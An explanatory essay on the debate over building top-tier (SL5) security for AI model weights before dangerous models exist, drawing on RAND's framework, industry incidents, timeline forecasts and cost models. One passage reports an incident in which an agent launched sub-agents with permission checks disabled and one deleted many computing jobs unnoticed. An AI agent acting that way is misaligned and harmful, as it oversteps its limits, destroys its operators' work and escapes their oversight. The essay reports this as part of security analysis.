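# Objections to Building Top-Tier Security for AI Model Weights Before Dangerous Models Exist

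## What top-tier weight security is, and the case for building it early

Weight security is the protection of a trained AI model against theft. A model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their strongest models on guarded servers, and customers send requests and get answers without receiving the weights.

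People who work on AI risk disagree about how strong the security around model weights should be and how early companies should build it. Some researchers argue that before developers train a model with a dangerous capability, such as giving expert help with biological weapons or automating AI research, they must be able to stop the most capable states from stealing it. Others think this standard is too strict and comes too early.

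### What a thief gets

Most of a model's cost is in training. RAND, an American research organisation whose 2024 study of weight theft supplies much of the debate's vocabulary, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief pays only to run the model, not to train it. The thief also needs the architecture, which determines how the weights fit together, but RAND thought an attacker might work that out from the weights themselves.

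A stolen copy of a model's weights comes without most of the developer's safeguards. Companies guard against misuse partly with separate software, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, checks on who may open an account, and logs that investigators can search. This software runs on the developer's servers and isn't included with the weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of a document Anthropic published that month, the public model Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to invited users because of its skill at hacking. The difference is in the blocking classifiers, so someone who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

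Developers also train the model itself to refuse some requests. Stolen weights keep this training, but a thief can remove it, as Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people working on the strongest grade of weight security.

A developer can cancel a stolen password, but it can't delete stolen weights from a foreign government's computers. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked". It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that appeared in early 2024. Because published weights can't be recalled either, RAND saw no value in guarding particular copies of an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights.

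Model weights are easier to protect because they are large. The weights of a frontier model (one at or beyond the current state of the art) fill terabytes, so a company can slow a theft with an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave the network that holds them. At one megabit per second, a single terabyte would take about three months to copy out. The know-how behind a model is much smaller, so a company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose its methods. RAND concentrated on weights partly because a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and Thiergart noted that an algorithmic secret worth stealing may be only a couple of lines of code.

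### The five security levels

RAND defines each security level as the protection needed to stop a corresponding class of attacker. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government information-security staff, senior security staff at AI companies and specialists in insider threats. They compiled 38 ways of gaining access to model weights, from password guessing to bribery to an armed break-in. They then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class.

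| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, the data centres of ordinary cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; outside security reviews; rewards for people who report flaws |
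| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; narrow software interfaces to the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data that the hardware enforces; encryption of weights even while in use; four independent layers |
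| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful | Complete isolation from outside networks; constant supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

Top-tier weight security means protection at or near SL5, which is defined more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 will "likely" stop its class of attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations aimed at it. Even by definition, SL5 does not guarantee protection.

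The difficulty jumps after SL3. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but available to states, so a company that prepares only for criminals has no reason to consider them. From SL4 upward, RAND assumes that the attacker knows of many software flaws that nobody else has found. Ordinary software assurances offer little protection against such an attacker, so the critical protections have to be in the hardware, which may change how companies set up their data centres.

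At SL5, copies of the weights that no product is using sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. The rules on moving data are strict enough that even authorized staff could not carry a large amount out of the room. Engineers disable most communication functions in the equipment. Software and hardware come only from in-house teams or extremely reliable suppliers. The model takes the same time to produce every answer, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from its timing. Nobody may plug an outside device into a critical production system to diagnose a failure. RAND also asked for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held Top Secret material.

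A model that serves customers over the internet cannot run on an isolated network, and securing such a model to SL5 is an unsolved problem. RAND recommended that engineers develop something like a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant device that organisations use to hold encryption keys, with an interface suited to AI models. A year later, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a developer could serve a model at all under SL5.

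In 2024, RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It had left out any measure that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the measures it described could be developed but hadn't been yet. RAND thought that implementing all of them would probably require help from the national security community.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but they disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an operation that a top state prioritized. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, and about egress limits. Some called egress limits incredibly useful and said they need not hinder legitimate work, while others thought them both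 ineffective and ruinous to it. The most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

This disagreement matters more than RAND's security levels suggest, because either extreme view would defeat the case for early SL5 work. If SL3 stops everyone, the higher levels are unnecessary, and if nothing stops a determined great power, they are futile. The case depends on the middle position, that SL5 measures make theft by the strongest states much harder but not impossible. RAND's researchers took that position, but nothing in the public record tests it directly. Their strongest consensus was on more modest steps. Many experts independently named good basic security infrastructure and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, as the most promising. Confidential computing was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024.

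### The argument for starting early

The case for starting early depends on three premises: theft of the weights is irreversible, the security takes longer to build than the warning of dangerous models will allow, and a company can start building it now without committing to use it.

Securing weights too late is harder to correct than securing them too early, because a company can relax its controls but cannot take back a stolen copy. Acting too early still uses money and effort that could have gone elsewhere. RAND argued that once a malicious actor has the weights, the barrier to unrestricted misuse is low, and Thiergart argued that the developer loses all say over who uses the model and for what purpose. These claims are hard to dispute as descriptions of what happens to the copy, but the resulting harm depends on what the model can do and how long it stays ahead of models that anyone can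 download.

The second premise compares lead time, which is how long a given level of security takes to build, with warning time, which is how far in advance a developer knows that a dangerous model is coming. If lead time is longer, a developer that waits for the warning before starting work leaves an exposure gap, a period in which the dangerous model exists without the security it needs. The gap equals the lead time minus the warning time. If the security takes three years to build and the developer has one year of warning, the gap is two years, and starting a year earlier shortens it by a year.

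RAND argued for starting early because some SL5 measures may take years, and it called for investment "starting today" in case AI improved quickly. It advised that an organisation should ordinarily finish one level before paying for the next, since costs climb steeply. A company that must climb several levels in a few years should instead identify the slow measures from the higher levels and start them in parallel. Thiergart said in May 2025 that she thought human-level AI might be less than two years away. She wanted the infrastructure for SL5 built within one to two years, and judged the effort to be already about three years late.

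AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argues that waiting for a formal trigger does not solve the problem. Developers have published policies that tie stronger security to particular capabilities, but a company may not have that security ready when a model develops those capabilities. AI Lab Watch also notes that all of these policies leave the company room to abandon the plan.

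However, the lead time and the warning time are both guesses. No company has built SL5 protection around a frontier model, so there is no precedent for how long it takes, and the length of the warning depends on forecasts of AI progress. The premise holds if SL5 takes years and dangerous capabilities arrive with months of notice, but it weakens if SL5 can be built much faster or the notice is much longer.

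The remaining premise is that preparing for SL5 doesn't commit a company to using it, which is meant to make these uncertainties tolerable. The SL5 Task Force's stated mission is to create the "optionality" for American AI companies to deploy SL5 within three years. Its members would do the research, design the equipment and work out procedures, and each company could decide later whether its models justified the burden. RAND likewise presented its levels as a way to match security measures to attackers, and left open what level any particular model needs.

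Creating the option requires development work as well as plans. Thiergart argued that government methods do not transfer directly to AI companies because security clearances take too long, many key engineers are not US citizens, and few would move to a remote site beside the data centre. Extreme compartmentalisation, where each employee sees only a small part of the work, would reduce productivity too much. The industry would have to adapt government practice where it can and invent the rest, which takes time whether or not anyone ever deploys the result.

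Keeping this option open also costs money. RAND wrote that SL5 means rethinking how companies build data centres, so a company that wants to keep the option may have to build differently now. Research into isolated computing costs much less than a data centre designed for isolation. Much of the disagreement over early work is about which of the two its supporters are asking for.

Thiergart gave another reason that does not depend on theft. Security protects a model's confidentiality, by preventing copying, and its integrity, by preventing tampering. She argued that if rival states use AI to do much of the work of improving AI, each will have a strong incentive to sabotage the other's models, perhaps so subtly that the damage goes unnoticed for a long time. A country whose models were already as good as its rival's could gain little from stealing the rival's weights and still gain a great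 deal from corrupting them. Many of the same defenses protect against both theft and sabotage.

### Where the developers stand

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. She stressed that no company states its level publicly. AI Lab Watch concluded that companies were not on track to resist state-level theft by 2027. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published after the spring of 2026, put the industry at roughly SL3.

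On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on assessments that reached a similar conclusion. According to the fullest retelling, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic disputed the characterisation and said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

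The Financial Times story therefore deserves less weight than a security audit would. An outside assessor has to infer which controls exist and how well they work, and can err in either direction. Still, the placing agrees with the earlier informal estimates, and Anthropic has conceded the most relevant limits of its security. Its *Risk Report* (2026), as summarized by rud.is, describes protections designed against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states with chains of previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

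Anthropic does have substantial protections. It listed ten controls, including egress limits, two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, and hourly re-authentication for staff with privileged cloud accounts. It attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted the caveats without saying which controls they applied to, so an outsider cannot tell how complete the list is in practice.

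Anthropic also expects the task to get harder. Each new computing site adds places to attack, and the sites are run by different providers, some with less mature security than others. Models improve faster than defences do, which helps attackers. And as the company closes other ways to misuse or imitate its models, through stricter customer checks and obstacles to distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs), stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

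Thiergart urged developers to treat AI models as a new type of insider threat, and an incident in Anthropic's report shows why monitoring them is difficult. An employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) an open-ended assignment on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to launch more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out about the agents when they noticed the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

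According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies have begun to recruit from the American intelligence services, and the head of Strider, a private intelligence firm, says that spies now target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its 2024 study, says the companies could do a lot more and the government should require it. The steps Rosen named are isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers, and restricting what employees can access. She acknowledged that these steps could slow model improvement.

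### The breach record

As of December 2025, no theft of a frontier model's weights by a hostile state had been publicly confirmed. The Meta and Mistral models leaked in a different way, after each company gave copies to outsiders and one recipient passed the model on.

The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is weaker evidence that none has happened than it looks. RAND reported that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief would also copy the weights, so the victim would not notice a missing file. But the lack of a confirmed theft doesn't establish that undetected thefts have happened, because it fits equally well with there having been none.

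Several lesser breaches are public. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private details of its technology. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. The key worked for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had reached the weights.

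The contractors could query the model but did not possess it. Their route still matters for weight security because they came in through a supplier, and RAND's SL3 benchmark already requires suppliers to be as secure as the company they serve. Another lapse also involved contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors, covering about 50,000 people, ran without the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biological requests. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what it would have caught, and the company took eleven months to notice. A later review of the stored conversations found no evidence of concerning misuse.

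In September 2026, news broke that outside researchers had entered OpenAI's systems with the help of a competitor's model. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) identified them as members of Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. According to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, they were working within a bug-hunting programme, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding its weaknesses. The break-in was a friendly test and fell well short of stealing terabytes of weights. But it is relevant to RAND's classes of attacker, which rest on 2024 estimates of what groups of a given size could do. If three people with a commercial AI model can now do what once took a larger team, a defence built for SL3 may stop fewer attackers than intended.

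What these defences protect is also becoming more valuable. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. An adversary that stole these discoveries, or a model able to reproduce them, could in principle read large amounts of secret Western data.

### The objections

Critics of building top-tier weight security early give six main reasons.

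- Forecasts of when dangerous models will arrive, and of what they will be able to do, are too uncertain to justify the cost.
- Stolen weights soon lose their value, because newer models overtake them.
- Companies can add the security quickly, with a government's help, once the need is plain.
- One company cannot solve the problem alone, since a thief can turn to a less careful rival.
- Early hardening slows the research that is supposed to make AI safe.
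- Strong security feeds secrecy, and with it the race between companies and between states.

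## The objection that forecasts are too uncertain to justify the cost

Nobody knows when a dangerous model will arrive, and top-tier weight security would be expensive. People who raise this objection can accept that a theft would do great harm, but they argue that a company would have to commit money and scarce staff to it years in advance, based on forecasts that keep changing, and would lose most of what it spent too early.

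### Moving dates and unclear thresholds

Forecast dates do change. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, regularly updates its estimates of when AI will take over the work of building AI. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Within one quarter, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030, which left them still about two years apart. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they moved their dates sharply earlier.

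Instead of relying on forecasts, a company could wait until tests show that its models have become dangerous. Anthropic tried something close to this, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of its safety policy, thinks the approach had serious flaws. In May 2025 the company switched on its ASL-3 protections, a package of security controls and filters for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it did so because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects to be in it for a long time.

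Karnofsky also thinks that heavy consequences distort the measurement of a model's capabilities. Under the older policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow its work. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models fell short of those thresholds, though he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls. In its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

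Karnofsky also worries about wasted effort. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves in that time without pausing development or slowing it about as much. The company could attempt "Hail Marys", which he thought would probably waste resources, or improve its security step by step. He suspects that the earlier push to protect weights, especially the work on egress limits, drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks, though he still considers the egress limits a pretty good bet.

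The objection comes in two versions that rest on opposite forecasts. If dangerous models are a decade away, security built now will be designed for hardware that is obsolete by the time it is needed. If they are only a year or two away, the security won't be ready in time, and the effort should go elsewhere.

### Waiting to learn, and harm that lasts

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a formal version of the argument for waiting in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can make an irreversible investment now or later holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it invests. The project therefore has to cover its own cost and also make up for the lost chance to wait and learn, which is worth more when the future is more uncertain.

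Suppose a security programme costs $10 billion. There is an even chance that dangerous models come soon, in which case the programme prevents $24 billion of losses; otherwise it prevents nothing. A company that invests today prevents $12 billion of losses on average, so it can expect to gain $2 billion. If waiting a year will reveal whether dangerous models are coming soon, the company can invest only if they are. It then gains $14 billion half the time, or $7 billion on average. Waiting is better by $5 billion, even though investing today also has a positive expected gain.

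Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher reached what looks like the opposite result in 1974. They considered whether to develop wild land when development would destroy it for good and its future value was uncertain. They concluded that a planner who expects to learn more should develop less now than the average costs and benefits would justify, because waiting preserves irreplaceable land that can still be developed later.

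Both results follow from one rule, which is to lean towards the choice that can still be changed. A company can't recover money it has sunk into a special building, but it can't recover stolen weights either, so the rule can't be applied until someone compares the two losses. In the example, suppose that a year's delay also allows thefts that do an average of $10 billion of damage in the bad future. The gain from waiting then falls from $7 billion to $2 billion, the same as the gain from investing at once. If the average damage is more than $10 billion, the company should invest at once.

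The example also assumes that the company will learn more during the year. If it doesn't, it has gained nothing by waiting and has been exposed for longer. Karnofsky's grey zone is a problem for the objection here. It shows that thresholds are hard to measure, but also that a company can take nine months, run a well-funded trial, and still not have the answer it was waiting for.

### A model of the exposure gap

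The comparison of lead time with warning time in the previous section assumed that both were known. Uncertainty about the arrival date needs a small extension. Let *s* be the time at which work on security starts, *L* the number of years it takes, and *T* the time at which the dangerous model arrives, all counted from today. The security is ready at *s* + *L*. If the model comes first, the gap is *s* + *L* − *T*, and if the security comes first the gap is zero. The expected exposure gap is the average over all possible arrival dates, each weighted by its probability:

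E[max(0, *s* + *L* − *T*)]

Suppose *L* is three years, the horizon the SL5 Task Force has set itself. Its work is still at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a draft standard, came out only in May. Suppose also that the model has a 20% chance of arriving in half a year, a 30% chance of arriving in two years, and a 50% chance of arriving in five years.

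| Work starts | Security ready | Gap if model comes at 0.5 years (20%) | Gap if at 2 years (30%) | Gap if at 5 years (50%) | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 3 | 2.5 years | 1 year | 0 | 0.8 years |
| In 1 year | Year 4 | 3.5 years | 2 years | 0 | 1.3 years |
| In 2 years | Year 5 | 4.5 years | 3 years | 0 | 1.8 years |
| In 3 years | Year 6 | 5.5 years | 4 years | 1 year | 2.8 years |

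Each year of delay adds a year of exposure if the model would have arrived before the security was ready anyway, and adds nothing if the security would have been ready with time to spare. The expected exposure added by a year of delay, in years, is therefore roughly the probability that the model arrives before the security is ready (*T* < *s* + *L*). In the example that probability is 50%, so the first year of delay adds half a year of expected exposure. After two years of delay, the security would be late even if the model arrived at the later date, so each further year adds a full year of exposure.

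The expected gap in this example is 0.8 years, even though security is ready at year 3 and the model arrives at year 3.2 on average. An early arrival lengthens the gap, but a late one can't shorten it below zero. A planner who used only the average arrival date would see no gap.

This is why a wider spread of dates around the same average can never shrink the expected gap. If the model is certain to arrive at 3.2 years, the gap is zero. If it is equally likely to arrive at 2.2 or 4.2 years, the expected gap is 0.4 years, and if it is equally likely to arrive at 0.2 or 6.2 years, the expected gap is 1.4 years. The spread makes no difference when the possible dates all fall before the security is finished or all fall after. Uncertainty about how long the security will take can't shrink the expected gap either, for the same reason.

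The argument from uncertainty still has some force, because a company deciding whether to wait cares about how much a delay would lengthen the gap between the model's arrival and the security being ready, as well as how long that gap would be. If the model will certainly arrive in two years and the security takes three, starting now leaves a gap of one year, and starting next year leaves two. If the model is instead equally likely to arrive in half a year or in three and a half, the expected gap from starting now grows to 1.25 years, but waiting a year adds only 0.75 years to it instead of a full year. Someone who is fairly sure that the model will come before the security can therefore reasonably argue that uncertainty about the date weakens the case for hurrying. Someone who expects the model to come comfortably later cannot, because in that case starting early is useful only because the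 date is uncertain.

Under the model, a short timeline is also not a good reason to give up. Even if the programme is bound to miss the first dangerous AI model, starting a year earlier protects later and probably stronger ones a year sooner. This reasoning can fail if the programme is unlikely ever to succeed, which is closer to Karnofsky's real objection.

### How the forecasts have fared

Over the past two years, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, so planners have reason not to take their dates at face value. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies generally overestimated it, and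 only slightly.

Benjamin Todd reports that his own forecasts underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 models would complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours 80% of the time. Models reached that level in April. In a 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

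Some forecasts were accurate. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviews forecasts of AI benchmark results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, and most of the others were fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That miss is especially important because hacking is one of the abilities that would make a stolen model dangerous.

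The largest correction came in November, in response to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's own contribution had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. In August, even under the most aggressive forecaster's model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. All of the forecasters now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

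Supporters of the objection can fairly say that these forecasts are unstable. The group moved its dates by more than a year in response to one report, and METR's own range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But in the exposure model, the direction of the errors also matters. If a planner moves 20 percentage points of probability from the five-year date to the two-year date, the expected gap from starting now rises from 0.8 to 1.0 years, and the first year of delay adds 0.7 years to the gap instead of 0.5.

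Eighteen months is a short record, and benchmark scores don't show when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet, so abilities can arrive well before their consequences. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Cleo Nardo (2026) argues that AI forecasters have predicted technical progress well but have done much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, which will increasingly shape what happens. For weight security, the arrival date of dangerous capabilities may therefore be easier to forecast than whether a foreign government will try to steal a particular model, or what it would do with it.

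### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's recent filings for its stock-market listing show how late the warning can come, even for the company that can observe its own models most closely. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly comes in large part from automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a model's effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold.

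*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said the finding did not rest on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

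Outside reviewers at METR found the call just as close. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*, that METR based its estimate on internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and on interviews with staff. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's unredacted August report implied a speed-up of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. It thought the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

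Critics can take this as proof that thresholds are too vague to justify spending billions. As Zinner points out, a determination based on expectations depends on forecasts, and some of Anthropic's are not public. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or when it expects them, so outsiders can't check whether the alarm is justified.

The same facts also weaken the case for waiting, which depends on the news arriving early enough to act on. Anthropic has said that it recognised an earlier acceleration only afterwards, partly because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. A company in that position may get no warning. For models past this threshold, the policy that grew out of Karnofsky's rewrite recommends security at roughly SL4 for the whole industry, which is higher than outsiders rate any developer today. Anthropic's plan for itself is more modest,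 but it includes "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers.

A developer can also move *T*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He said the main aims were to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he left open a longer delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

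A developer that is always willing to delay a model until its security is ready can keep its exposure gap at zero, whatever the forecasts. But a late start on security then delays the model, and Amodei described even six weeks as very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the worked example, a model that could arrive at year 2 would have to wait until year 3 for its security. Few companies would accept a delay eight or nine times as long as Anthropic's six weeks, so in practice a late start probably means exposure.

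### What the security would cost

Public estimates of the cost are scarce. An essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the construction of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. It gives no breakdown, and no separate figure for SL4, for the research that comes first, or for the pilot sites. It was written by researchers behind RAND's study of weight theft. They advocate the programme, so critics may suspect them of guessing low, though people also tend to guess high for large secure buildings.

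The industry is already spending far more than this on computing. Anthropic alone has commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If "tens of billions" means $30 billion, the facilities would cost just under 4% of that, and at $90 billion they would cost about 11%. The comparison is loose, because the commitments run over several years and IFP wants the government to own the facilities, with private partners helping to run them. Still, it shows that the industry could afford the facilities, and that the American government could afford them more easily.

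A company that added unfamiliar security requirements to everything it builds could lose more from delays than it spends on construction and equipment. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which models data-centre economics, estimates that opening a year late costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose over $5 billion for each year that the requirements delayed it. Security can also slow researchers' work, which is discussed under the objection about safety research.

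But waiting has construction costs too. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that building security features in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and sometimes the only way. Operators are building data centres at an unprecedented rate, with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment planned each year. Every site built without those features is also an investment that is hard to undo, so Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning applies to it as much as to a secure site. A company that delays security while building at this speed gives up the option of securing those sites cheaply.

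A developer or government can reduce the risk of waste by spending in stages. IFP proposes a feasibility study first, then small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones, and full-scale construction only if the pilots succeed. In an emergency, the pilots could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Engineers could start on such sites now. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that proven technology is enough to build them, provided users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits rule the sites out for most commercial work. Each stage costs a fraction of the next and provides some of the knowledge that critics want to wait for. IFP's plan would make the tools for SL5 ready without deploying all of them.

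### The ratio that decides it

The choice between starting now and starting next year comes down to a comparison of two sums. By waiting, a company saves what the money can earn elsewhere for a year. It also saves the whole cost of the programme if the year's news shows that nobody needs it. Against this it must set the added exposure, multiplied by the harm it expects from each year of exposure. Starting now is the better choice when

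*P* × *p* × *H* > (*r* + *q*) × *C*

where *P* is the probability that the model arrives before the security, *p* the yearly chance of a theft that the finished security would have stopped, *H* the harm from such a theft, *r* the yearly return on money spent elsewhere, *q* the chance that a year's news cancels the programme, and *C* its cost.

To use invented but plausible numbers, if a construction programme costs $30 billion, the money could otherwise earn 5% a year, and the chance of cancellation is 20%, waiting a year saves $7.5 billion. If *P* is 50%, starting now is worthwhile once the expected harm exceeds $15 billion for each year of exposure. That means a preventable theft would have to do more than $150 billion of harm if its yearly chance, *p*, is 10%, or more than $1.5 trillion if *p* is 1%. A company that thought states would get in regardless, or that the programme would probably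 fail, should put *p* lower still and wait.

The case for waiting looks weaker at the research stage. If the research cost $300 million, a hundredth as much, waiting a year would save $75 million. It would also delay completion by a full year, because everything else has to follow the research. Starting now would then be worthwhile if the expected harm were at least $150 million a year, as it would be with a 1% chance each year of a $15 billion theft.

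The two sides disagree mostly about *p* and *C*, and less about when a dangerous model will arrive. Karnofsky doubts that a fast-moving company can achieve security against the strongest states in the near term, and he counts slower AI development among the costs of trying. RAND's researchers think the protection is achievable with government help, and IFP counts mainly the cost of preparing it. There is little public evidence on *p*, since nobody has confirmed a state theft of frontier weights and one could have gone undetected. Lifland and colleagues guess that if a developer trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights as well. A company can justify delaying the buildings if it doubts that SL5 would work, but to justify delaying the research, it would have to think a preventable theft extremely unlikely or its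 harm fairly small.

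## The objection that stolen weights soon lose their value

Whether early security is worth its cost depends partly on how much harm a theft would do. Some people expect the harm to be small because AI models go out of date quickly. If newer models overtake a stolen one within months, a company that spends billions on security is protecting something that will soon lose most of its value.

### Why a theft might gain little

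The leading companies replace their best models every few months. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring public model on one index of AI ability. It was the third Fable model in six months, so a thief who had copied Fable 5 on its release in June would have been two versions behind.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the first day a public closed model reached a given score on that index and the day a major open-weight model with that score was released. Several flagship releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026),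 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that recent open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

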